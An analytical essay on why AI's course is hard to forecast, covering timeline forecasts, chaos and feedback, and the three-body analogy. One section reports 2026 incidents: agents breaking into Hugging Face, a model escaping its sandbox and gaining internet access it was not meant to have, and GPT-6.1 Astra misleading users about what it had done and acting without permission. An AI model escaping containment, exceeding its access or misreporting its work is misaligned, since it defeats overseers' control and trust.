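# Why AI's long-run course is hard to forecast: uncertain technology and a society that reacts to it

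## What is being forecast, and how forecasts fail

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and how societies will change as a result. Together, these developments over years or decades make up AI's trajectory. Forecasters disagree about the lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks) at which such estimates are no longer reliable. Some think AI adds new uncertainty to societies that were already hard to forecast, because the technology advances unevenly and because people, firms and governments change its course by reacting to it.

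Current forecasts differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that models AI progress, is near the early end. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each gave median dates, which they considered as likely to be too late as too early. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts to earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. The panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most mental work.

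| Milestone | What counts as reaching it | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project, April 2026) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear at the time |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | A company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
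| Top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026) | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median years of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | Most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gives 80% |

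The forecasts differ partly because they date different milestones. A company could dispense with its programmers well before AI could do the work of lawyers and accountants. They also rest on different conditions. The experts' median year of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying their median probability that it does (80%) by the 50% chance that it would then arrive by 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional median is later. For the automated-coder dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that they had not made clear whether they were forecasting for the real world or for one where nobody slows development down, and chose the second.

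Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. Top-expert-dominating AI requires more skill than the panel's AGI, yet the AI Futures forecasters give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the median expert gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it comes before 2100. The two groups also answered at different times. In the interval, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on how far AI now speeds up research at the AI company Anthropic. Lifland had put the superhuman researcher at about 2030, but after METR's report he said 2027. The commentator Zvi, who read the same evidence, puts the chance of that milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

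### Capability, deployment and social change

A forecast about AI may concern capability (what systems can do), deployment (how widely people use them) or social change (what becomes of jobs, politics and daily life). A program may read scans as well as a radiologist for years before hospitals rely on it, and once they do, the number of radiologists may rise or fall. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, draws the same distinction and says that people disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they mix these targets.

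Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047 and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. They link the 69-year gap to the time deployment takes, but this is doubtful because respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible, regardless of whether employers would choose to adopt it. RAND acknowledges that different framings of a single definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

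Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel placed AI on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their broad effect on society. On average, they gave a 70% chance that AI will have at least the impact of electricity by 2040, but their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Most of the upheaval they expect by 2040 would therefore come from systems that fall short of AGI, so a forecaster could predict the upheaval correctly even with a badly wrong date for AGI.

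The opposite combination has already occurred, in a forecast that foresaw what the software would do but misjudged how a government would respond. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of the years to 2027, and the AI Futures Project graded part of it in August 2026. The group judged the chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", "very on-point". In the chapter on mid-2026, China's leadership consolidates the country's AI projects and gives heavy priority to computing power. As far as the group could tell, this had not happened. They named public attention to AI as their biggest error, although they also suspected they had picked a poor survey to measure it.

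### Five sources of error

Even someone who knows everything about a fair die can say only that the next roll has a one in six chance of being a six. A process with this kind of randomness, where the same start can lead to different outcomes, is called stochastic. Randomness makes single outcomes much harder to predict than totals. In 6,000 rolls, the number of sixes will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100.

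Fixed laws completely govern a chaotic system, but it can look random from outside because tiny differences grow fast. If a pool player breaks the rack twice, with the cue ball a hair's breadth from where it stood the first time, the balls end up in quite different places. The Lyapunov time of such a system is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7 (the number *e*). If that time is *T*, an error of size *d* becomes *d* × *e*^(*t*/*T*) after a time *t*, for as long as it stays small. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely therefore extends the useful forecast by only about 2.3 Lyapunov times.

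Unlike billiard balls, people can react to a forecast and change the outcome. When a traffic app warns of a jam on the motorway, enough drivers may take the back road to keep the motorway clear and make the warning false. This effect of a forecast, or of beliefs about the future, on the thing forecast is called reflexivity. It can also help a forecast come true. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was following a regular curve. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the curve predicted progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association adopted it for the industry's formal roadmap, which made it partly a plan.

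Reflexivity is one kind of feedback, which occurs when an effect acts on its own cause. Feedback can amplify a change, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, or dampen it, as when a thermostat turns down the heating in a warm room. The gain of a feedback loop is the share of a change that one pass around the loop adds back, and it is negative when the loop dampens the change.

Forecasts can also fail because of a regime change. In forecasting, this means a change in the process that produces the data, after which the old trend no longer applies. For example, a commuter may have ten years of accurate records showing a stable average drive of 25 minutes, but those records won't help predict the drive on the morning a bridge on the route closes.

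The last source of error is not knowing which model is right. Two builders looking at the same damp wall will predict different things for next winter if one blames a leaking pipe and the other blames groundwater. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people cannot agree on the right model, on the probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. AI forecasters face a similar problem. Many extrapolate from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges in its August update that nobody knows what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would.

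After a forecast misses, it can be hard to tell why. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group then inferred a factor of 1.7 from METR's report. An unlikely event may have happened by chance, the process may have changed as AI took over more of the research, or the model may have been wrong from the start. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but could not reach a strong conclusion. The answer matters for the next forecast because a change in the process would be a reason to rebuild the model, while bad luck would not.

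### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

An ordinary forecast gives the probability of an event, such as the Democrats winning the next election. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses this example and adds that people who ask the second kind of question usually want to know the win's causal effect on the market. A conditional forecast does not give that effect. If voters turned to the Democrats whenever the economy was already weakening, crashes would follow Democratic wins more often even if the wins caused none of them. A date for AGI "assuming no slowdown" is also a conditional forecast and needs similar caution, because it does not include the probability of a slowdown, which depends on politics.

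A scenario is a consistent account of one way the future could go, and its writers do not claim that it is the likely one unless they attach a probability. *AI 2027* is hard to classify because Kokotajlo and colleagues presented it as "one of many possible futures" but also named predictive accuracy as their goal. Many readers took the title as a predicted date. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI at the time of publication, with medians somewhat later. The most likely year can fall before the median when the probabilities have a long tail towards later years.

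Lifland defended detailed scenarios in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI research (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through events in detail produces specific hypotheses, which have value even when a particular one is unlikely. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. A planner can still use it to identify signposts, which are observable events chosen in advance as evidence that one scenario is becoming more likely than another. Sarma and colleagues suggest as one signpost AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, which would count against the scenarios with long timelines.

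### Two senses in which AI is stochastic

Forecasters try to predict AI progress, among other things, and that progress is uneven. METR's task horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. A system with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the system itself takes.

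When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which meant that most of the increase expected by the end of the year had already occurred.

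Progress is uneven over longer periods too. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself, which would make it amplifying feedback rather than chance.

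The other sense concerns the systems. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random using those probabilities. Two runs on the same task can therefore diverge at an early word, and one can end with a working program while the other does not. A 50% success rate does not measure how much results vary between runs, since a system that always solved half of the tasks and never the other half would score the same. Over many runs the variation mostly averages out, as with the die. Rare behaviour is the exception, because something that happens once in a million runs happens about ten times a day in a system that people run ten million times a day.

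How much either kind of variation matters outside the laboratory depends on how well test scores carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that they carry over badly. Benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and he points to data from inside OpenAI and Google showing much shorter horizons on real work. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not released comparably detailed figures. Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak evidence against his argument.

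People disagree about how much of AI's trajectory anyone can foresee. Some argue that AI makes society harder to predict, and compare the situation to the three-body problem in physics, where three masses pull on one another and their paths soon become unpredictable. Defenders of trend forecasting reply that the main curves have stayed regular enough to extrapolate, whatever happens around them. A third group distrusts all long-run forecasts, including the forecast of growing unpredictability, and would rather prepare for several futures. The three groups differ on three questions of fact: how accurate technical and social forecasts have been, whether the reactions of people, firms and governments amplify or dampen change, and whether anyone can recognise a break in a trend in time to act on it. On the first question, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*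 (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasters underestimated the pace of progress over the past 18 months. Trend forecasters and their critics can each cite this finding in their favour.

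## The case that AI makes society harder to predict

The case for growing unpredictability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies already resist long-range forecasting, because their future depends on things that nobody yet knows or has decided.
2. AI adds situations without precedent, faster change, new actors, and automated systems that react to one another.
3. People, firms and governments respond to AI and to what they expect from it, and their responses change what AI companies build and release.
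4. Therefore the uncertainties compound instead of merely adding up. A wrong forecast of the technology produces a wrong forecast of the response, which in turn spoils the next forecast of the technology.

Different writers defend different parts of this case. Decades before modern AI, the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that societies are unpredictable. The machine-learning researchers Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues explain in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) what changes when AI systems act among people who adjust to them. Jedlička examines society's response in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes scenarios in which the public stays passive. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) comes closest to concluding that AI makes society harder to predict, tracing a class of AI risks to "inherently unpredictable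 interactions" between fast-improving AI and the societies that use it.

### Why societies already resist long-range forecasts

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) argues against the idea that history follows laws that scholars could use to predict it. He reasons that what people know strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, since anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. AI research depends heavily on new knowledge, and a forecaster who could describe the method behind the best systems of 2040 would already have invented it.

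This argument rules out less than it may seem to, because the rate of progress can be predictable even when the discoveries behind it are not. Chip makers could use Moore's curve to estimate how many transistors to expect, but not to predict which inventions would make them possible. Popper himself accepted conditional predictions in the social sciences.

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre kept the argument about invention and added three more sources of unpredictability. People cannot predict decisions they have not yet made, so they cannot predict how those decisions will affect others. Rivals try to predict each other while hiding their own plans, often in several contests at once. Trivial accidents, such as the cold Napoleon is said to have had at Waterloo, can have large effects. But MacIntyre also listed things that keep social life predictable, including shared timetables and stable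 statistics.

Jedlička points out that revolutions, coups and wars often surprise even the people who take part in them, and he cites research on thresholds to explain why. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the basic model in 1978. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to a person who needs 99, so all 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needs one is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots alone and nobody joins. A pollster who surveyed both crowds beforehand would have found them almost identical.

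### What AI adds

Developers usually train an AI system on past data and test it on a fixed set of problems. The standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step includes P(s′|s,a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the system takes action a in state s. In this model, P does not depend on the system's strategy, π. Trivedi and colleagues argue that this assumption fails once people use the system widely, because people, institutions and other programs see how it behaves and adjust. The probabilities then depend on π, so P_π(s′|s,a) ≠ P(s′|s,a).

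An imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027 illustrates how AI could make society harder to predict. Competing booking programs have learned to reserve tables they may not need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match demand that does not exist. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people cannot get dinner, even though each program did its task correctly. When a program exploits an old pattern more aggressively, everyone else's adjustments make that pattern obsolete faster.

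Trivedi and colleagues think forecasters cannot solve this problem by predicting society's adjustments too, for several reasons. Large-scale use of a new system creates situations that have never existed, so past data cannot show how people behave in them. People may also change their behaviour in response to the forecasts themselves. And the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of actors. Ten actors with three options each can produce 59,049 joint outcomes, and twenty can produce about 3.5 billion. Modellers usually make the problem manageable by treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed, which leaves out the adjustments they set out to predict.

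They address an AI system that tries to predict and steer the world by itself, but a human forecaster faces the same obstacles. The explosion of combinations is the least worrying obstacle when the forecaster only needs a total, such as the sum of many die rolls. It is more serious when a few actors decide the outcome, because individual decisions, such as one company's choice to release or withhold a model, do not average out. Jedlička observes that a small group of corporations controls leading AI research.

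Speed also makes forecasting harder. According to Trivedi and colleagues, changes that would take an organisation months can take days with AI, while laws, skills and customs may take years to adjust. A legislature can therefore spend a year writing rules for a kind of system that companies have replaced by the time it finishes.

Two real cases of systems reacting to one another come from markets, where programs make the same sort of decision thousands of times. In research that Trivedi and colleagues cite, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any explicit communication. They also cite the Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices in 2010, as the kind of instability that automated trading can produce. These cases show that interacting programs can surprise their makers, but they don't show that such programs make a whole society less predictable.

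Kilian gives a broader example. He says nobody had been watching for the effects of content-selection algorithms on teenage suicide or voting until the algorithms reached a certain level of sophistication. But he also grants that every general-purpose technology, including electricity and the personal computer, has had indirect effects that spread through society. If AI's effects are harder to foresee than electricity's were, the reason must be how fast AI changes, how much it does by itself, or how many parts of life it reaches at once.

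### How society's response changes AI's course

Jedlička's paper responds to accounts of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their functions. He objects that these accounts contain only amplifying feedback, in which harm leads to more harm and nobody organises to stop it. He sets out several mechanisms that could change this course.

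Interpretation is one source of reflexivity, because people act on what they believe about AI whether or not it is true. These beliefs can lead to organised action. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees an early parallel in the strikes and collective bargaining over AI in the creative industries. He notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. People whose income depends on AI companies could also organise to defend AI.

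People can react to the same AI product in opposite ways. Some users may grow attached to an AI companion or carer and defend it politically, while others may feel that it limits their freedom and turn against it, a response psychologists call reactance. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so it already spreads at different speeds in each, and Jedlička expects this to continue.

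He also includes lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse. Britain's railway companies fought over track width until Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846. He thinks early choices about AI, such as whether companies publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), could have similarly lasting effects. But lock-in only partly supports the case for unpredictability, because the width of British track, which was hard to forecast before 1846, became much easier to forecast afterwards.

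These mechanisms can begin to work before the technology arrives. A "technological singularity" is a hypothetical threshold, such as the arrival of AGI or a runaway improvement in AI, after which society changes profoundly. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people expect that threshold strongly enough to change how they develop, use or govern AI. The social singularity could come first and even prevent the technological one, which would make the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating.

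Jedlička supports this with historical analogies that he describes as mainly heuristic. He offers no predictive model and leaves later research to specify when a given mechanism becomes decisive. He therefore makes a good case that society's response can change AI's course, but says little about how often it will or by how much. He says the mechanisms expand the range of plausible futures, but more possible futures need not mean more uncertainty. Ten possible futures, one of them 95% likely, are easier to forecast than two that are equally likely.

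In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026), Nardo claims that the shift has already begun. Nardo argues that AI's course was mostly a technical matter until the middle of 2026, while politics was "dormant", but that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture now increasingly determine it. Nardo thinks forecasters have been worse at predicting these. Extending past trends can't answer the questions that matter, such as how the public will respond to warning shots, whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, and whether job losses will set off a populist backlash.

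Nardo cites a loss of precision as evidence. In 2021 Kokotajlo, working alone, wrote a single definite story about 2026. *AI 2027* drew on a team and months of modelling and looked only about two years ahead, yet it gave wide ranges of dates. This is weak support, since forecasters also give wider ranges when they become more careful. A better argument is that the AI Futures Project treats the political response as an outside input to its model. If Nardo is right about politics, the model leaves out a growing part of what it is meant to forecast.

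### From the Hugging Face incident to the White House accord

A real sequence of this kind took place in the second half of 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. On 4 August, leading AI companies met officials at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to end confusion over the regulation of the most advanced models. On 18 August, news broke that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), it did so after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

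In September a research model gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not intended, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, on 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had sometimes misled users about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission.

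By then OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. He invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to join the request if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down.

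On 29 September President Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six companies signed. It commits the companies to internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies set the first deadlines, which are to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

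The order of events makes the sequence look like one chain, but the evidence for its links varies a good deal.

| Earlier event | Later event | Evidence that one caused the other | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Training pause reported on 18 August | Heath places the pause after a model's escape from its sandbox | Followed in time; cause plausible |
| Unintended internet access, September | Second training pause | OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its defences, according to The Straits Times | Documented as causal |
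| Second training pause | Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI calls the model a separate case, according to Digital Trends | OpenAI denies a link |
| Poor results in internal tests | Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's head of safety systems gave these results as the reason | Documented as causal |
| Incidents since July | OpenAI's call to slow down | OpenAI wrote that the industry had not sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring | Followed in time; stated reason fits |
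| OpenAI's call to slow down | Florida's court request | Uthmeier appealed to Altman's words, but he had been suing OpenAI since June | Followed in time |
| Incidents since July | White House accord | The controls must keep AI systems from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally | Followed in time; wording suggests influence |
| White House accord | Deadlines of 3 December | Officials and companies met to discuss how to carry out the accord | Documented as causal |

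In most of the documented cases, something went wrong inside a single company and its managers reacted. The argument depends more on whether incidents also change public policy, and the evidence for that is thinner. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the accord was a way to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. Government and industry were already discussing rules at the start of August, so some agreement might have followed without the later incidents. The clause on unintended access is the best sign that those incidents shaped the accord.

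The July incident may also have influenced OpenAI in a way that no statement records. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that safety always involves a trade-off, in this case between a model that respects limits and one that keeps working when a task gets hard. After having to explain a break-in, OpenAI might well have struck that balance more cautiously than it would have in June. If so, the incident helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, even though OpenAI is right that the training pause did not.

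### Where the inference can fail

All three premises could be true and the conclusion still false. Suppose a technical surprise moves some AI milestone six months earlier or six months later, with equal chances, and society's response also moves it by six months one way or the other. Call the two shifts T and S. Their combined uncertainty, measured as variance (the average squared distance from the mean), is

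Var(T + S) = Var(T) + Var(S) + 2 Cov(T, S).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two shifts tend to go the same way, negative when they tend to oppose each other, and zero when they are unrelated. If it is zero, the variances add and the typical error is about 8.5 months. If the response always goes the same way as the surprise, for example because fast progress attracts more investment, the error is always 12 months. If the response always opposes the surprise, for example because fast progress frightens governments into slowing it down, the two cancel and the milestone arrives on the original date. The uncertainties compound only when the covariance is positive, and the premises do not determine its sign. Jedlička's own complaint about the gradual scenarios was that they left out responses that hold change back.

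The responses of 2026 partly offset one another. OpenAI stopped training in September and resumed in less than two weeks. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but plans to build later models on the same base. Trump unveiled a safety accord while continuing to support rapid development and more data centres. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that within days he had rejected such calls. A forecaster who ignored politics in June would have missed nearly every event in the table, but might still have predicted fairly accurately how capable the best models would be at the end of the year.

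Responses may also be easier to foresee than the argument suggests. Trivedi and colleagues write that the ways people, institutions and programs adapt are "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". It would have been easy to guess that a company whose agents had broken into another firm would tighten its controls, but harder to guess in which month and in what form. Whether this counts as unpredictable depends on what the forecast is for. An investor may need to know the month, while a legislator drafting rules for the next decade may not.

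AI might even make people more predictable. Kilian, who otherwise supports the case for unpredictability, warns that AI systems can narrow the range of choices that people and organisations consider by repeatedly steering them towards the options the systems have already judged best. He also mentions the belief that social media algorithms gradually shift users' preferences in ways that make their behaviour easier to predict. He treats this as a danger to human choice, and it may well be one, but people are easier to forecast when their choices have converged.

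Finally, the first premise limits how much unpredictability AI can add. If Popper and MacIntyre are right, nobody could ever have predicted which ideas would dominate politics in fifty years, so AI can't make that forecast any worse. But AI can undermine forecasts that used to work, such as five-year estimates of the demand for programmers. The claim that AI makes society harder to predict is most plausible if it means that AI reduces how far ahead social forecasts are better than guesses. Testing this would mean comparing the accuracy of forecasts of the same kind, made equally far ahead, from before and after AI came into wide use.

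## The three-body problem as an analogy

Writers on politics, business and AI borrow the three-body problem from physics because adding a third mass to a system that astronomers can forecast for centuries can make it unpredictable within a much shorter time. Physicists can estimate how long a forecast of such a system stays useful. If the comparison with AI held in detail, it would let us quantify the claim that AI shortens the time over which social forecasts are useful.

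### From two bodies to three

Two bodies pull on each other with equal force along the line between them. Their shared centre of mass therefore stays still or drifts in a straight line, and an astronomer only needs to work out how their separation changes. Newton's law of gravity supplies one equation for that separation. If the bodies stay together, its solution is an ellipse:

r = a(1 − ε²) / (1 + ε cos θ).

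Here *r* is the distance between the bodies, θ is the angle travelled since they were closest, *a* sets the size of the ellipse and ε sets how elongated it is. The bodies follow the same ellipse indefinitely, and errors in predicting their positions grow slowly. An astronomer who gets the length of an orbit wrong by one second will be a thousand seconds out after a thousand orbits.

This method fails when there is a third body, because the distance between any two then depends on the position of the third, which moves in response to them. In the late 1880s the French mathematician Henri Poincaré found that no formula of this kind covers three bodies in general, and that some of their orbits are what mathematicians now call chaotic.

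Chaos limits prediction more than the missing formula does. The physicist Peter Watson, in *The Planetary Orbit in Netflix's '3 Body Problem' Is Random and Chaotic*, points out that a computer can work out the paths of three bodies fairly easily, and that cosmologists run models with more than 10 billion. But the computer has to start from measured positions, which are never exact. Faster computation doesn't remove this limit. The magazine Down To Earth describes a neural network, built by Philip Breen and colleagues, that can solve three-body problems up to 100 million times faster than the best conventional program, but its users still need to know exactly where the bodies start.

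Many three-body systems are nevertheless quite predictable. Three bodies can follow certain special orbits, including a figure of eight. Astronomers forecast the Moon's path very precisely by solving for the Earth and Moon alone and then adding the Sun's effect as a small correction. In Alpha Centauri, the real triple star behind the Netflix series, two stars circle each other about every 80 years while the third stays far away. According to Watson, chaos arises when all three bodies are massive and fairly close together. Even then the chaos may not last, because two of the stars can eject the third and remain as an ordinary pair.

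Anyone who uses the analogy therefore has to show that the three forces in society are of comparable strength and that each strongly affects the others, not just that there are three of them.

### How long a forecast stays useful

Suppose a forecaster's starting measurement is wrong by δ, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ. If small errors grow at the rate λ, the Lyapunov time is 1/λ. Setting the error after a time *t*, δe^(λt), equal to Δ and solving for the time gives

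T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately divides δ by 1,000. This lengthens the forecast by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, Lyapunov times, however long it was before. If the Lyapunov time is one day, the forecast extends about a week further. The physics paper *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* concludes that, in general, the growth rate largely determines *T*, because *T* depends so weakly on the starting error.

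*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper on whether superintelligent machines could foresee the future, tests this on a simulated three-body system. With a starting error of about the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres), the forecast lasted 1,865 seconds. With an error ten trillion trillion times smaller (10⁻³⁵ metres, roughly the smallest length that can physically be measured), it lasted 10,394 seconds, 5.6 times as long.

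Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, worked out a case that a reader can check by hand. A pinball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the next. If the ball arrives a small distance *d* off its intended line, it meets the curved surface at an angle that is wrong by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles that error. By the time the ball has crossed to the next disk, it is off course by at least

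(2L/R) × d = 5d.

Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely than that. Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, can predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces, even though its motion is simple geometry and involves no chance.

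The physics paper *Predictability* warns that the rule for *T* is "too naive" for realistic systems. The growth rate λ is an average, and errors can grow much faster at some times than at others. The rule also assumes that errors are tiny, while forecasters usually care about errors that are already large. The three-body simulation may show the first problem. With a tolerance of about a metre, the rule predicts that the forecast should have become 3.5 times longer, but it became 5.6 times longer. Most of the error growth probably happened during close encounters between two of the bodies.

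A good value for λ helps only if the forecaster knows how it compares with the period being forecast. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives a Lyapunov time of typically less than a second for chaos in networks of neurons. The slow churning of the Earth's mantle may be chaotic too, but its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos there doesn't limit the forecasts people would want to make.

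How far ahead a chaotic trajectory can be forecast depends on its Lyapunov time, and nobody appears to have measured one for AI. If a forecast starts with a 1% error and the forecaster can tolerate a 100% error, it lasts ln 100, or about 4.6, Lyapunov times. That is under five years if the Lyapunov time is one year and 46 years if it is ten, and the trajectory could be chaotic in either case.

### Who uses the analogy, and for what

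Having more objects doesn't necessarily make a system harder to forecast. A litre of air contains vastly more than three molecules, yet engineers predict its pressure easily because the individual motions average out. Three comparable bodies are hard to forecast partly because there are too few of them to average out, and the few companies that lead AI research pose the same difficulty. In *The Black Swan*, Nassim Taleb remarks that the world is far more complicated than the three-body problem because it contains far more than three objects. Down To Earth quotes him in support of the view that the world's complexity may be growing faster than people's ability to model it. That view may be true, but a larger number of objects doesn't establish it.

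The investor Saurabh Gupta (2026), in *AI’s Three-Body Problem*, applies the analogy to the AI business. His three bodies are the laboratories that keep their models closed, led by OpenAI and Anthropic; the open-weight models, mostly Chinese, which anyone can download and run; and the companies that build applications on both. Demand for the closed models, he writes, has grown so fast that customers are now examining what they pay. Some open models come close to the best closed ones at a fraction of the price, so many application companies are building more on open models. Gupta argues that each group can change the others' course, but none can decide where the system ends up.

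Gupta says that three-body systems are notoriously difficult to predict, then forecasts the second half of 2026. He expects complaints about the price of the leading models to ease, customers to use several models rather than one, and American open-weight models to become real alternatives to Chinese ones. This is consistent, because chaotic systems are predictable over short periods, and four months may be short enough. But he doesn't estimate where the limit lies, and his reasons are about prices and competition and don't depend on the physics. He also writes of a still unsettled "equilibrium", which markets can reach but three stars in a chaotic orbit generally don't unless one of them leaves.

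Gupta co-founded the investment firm DST Global and oversees its holdings, which include the AI developer xAI and Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. His firm's returns therefore depend partly on which of the three groups captures the value that AI creates, the question he finds most interesting.

Others have chosen different bodies. *The Three-City Problem of Modern Life* (Burgis, 2022) uses Athens, Jerusalem and Silicon Valley, which stand roughly for reason, religion and technology. *Three Powers, No Referee*, a newsletter essay on the arms race from The Long Memo, uses three great powers. The essay mistakenly claims that three-body orbits are impossible to predict over long periods "even with perfect information". With perfect information, the future of a chaotic system would follow exactly from its laws. Prediction is difficult because nobody has perfect information.

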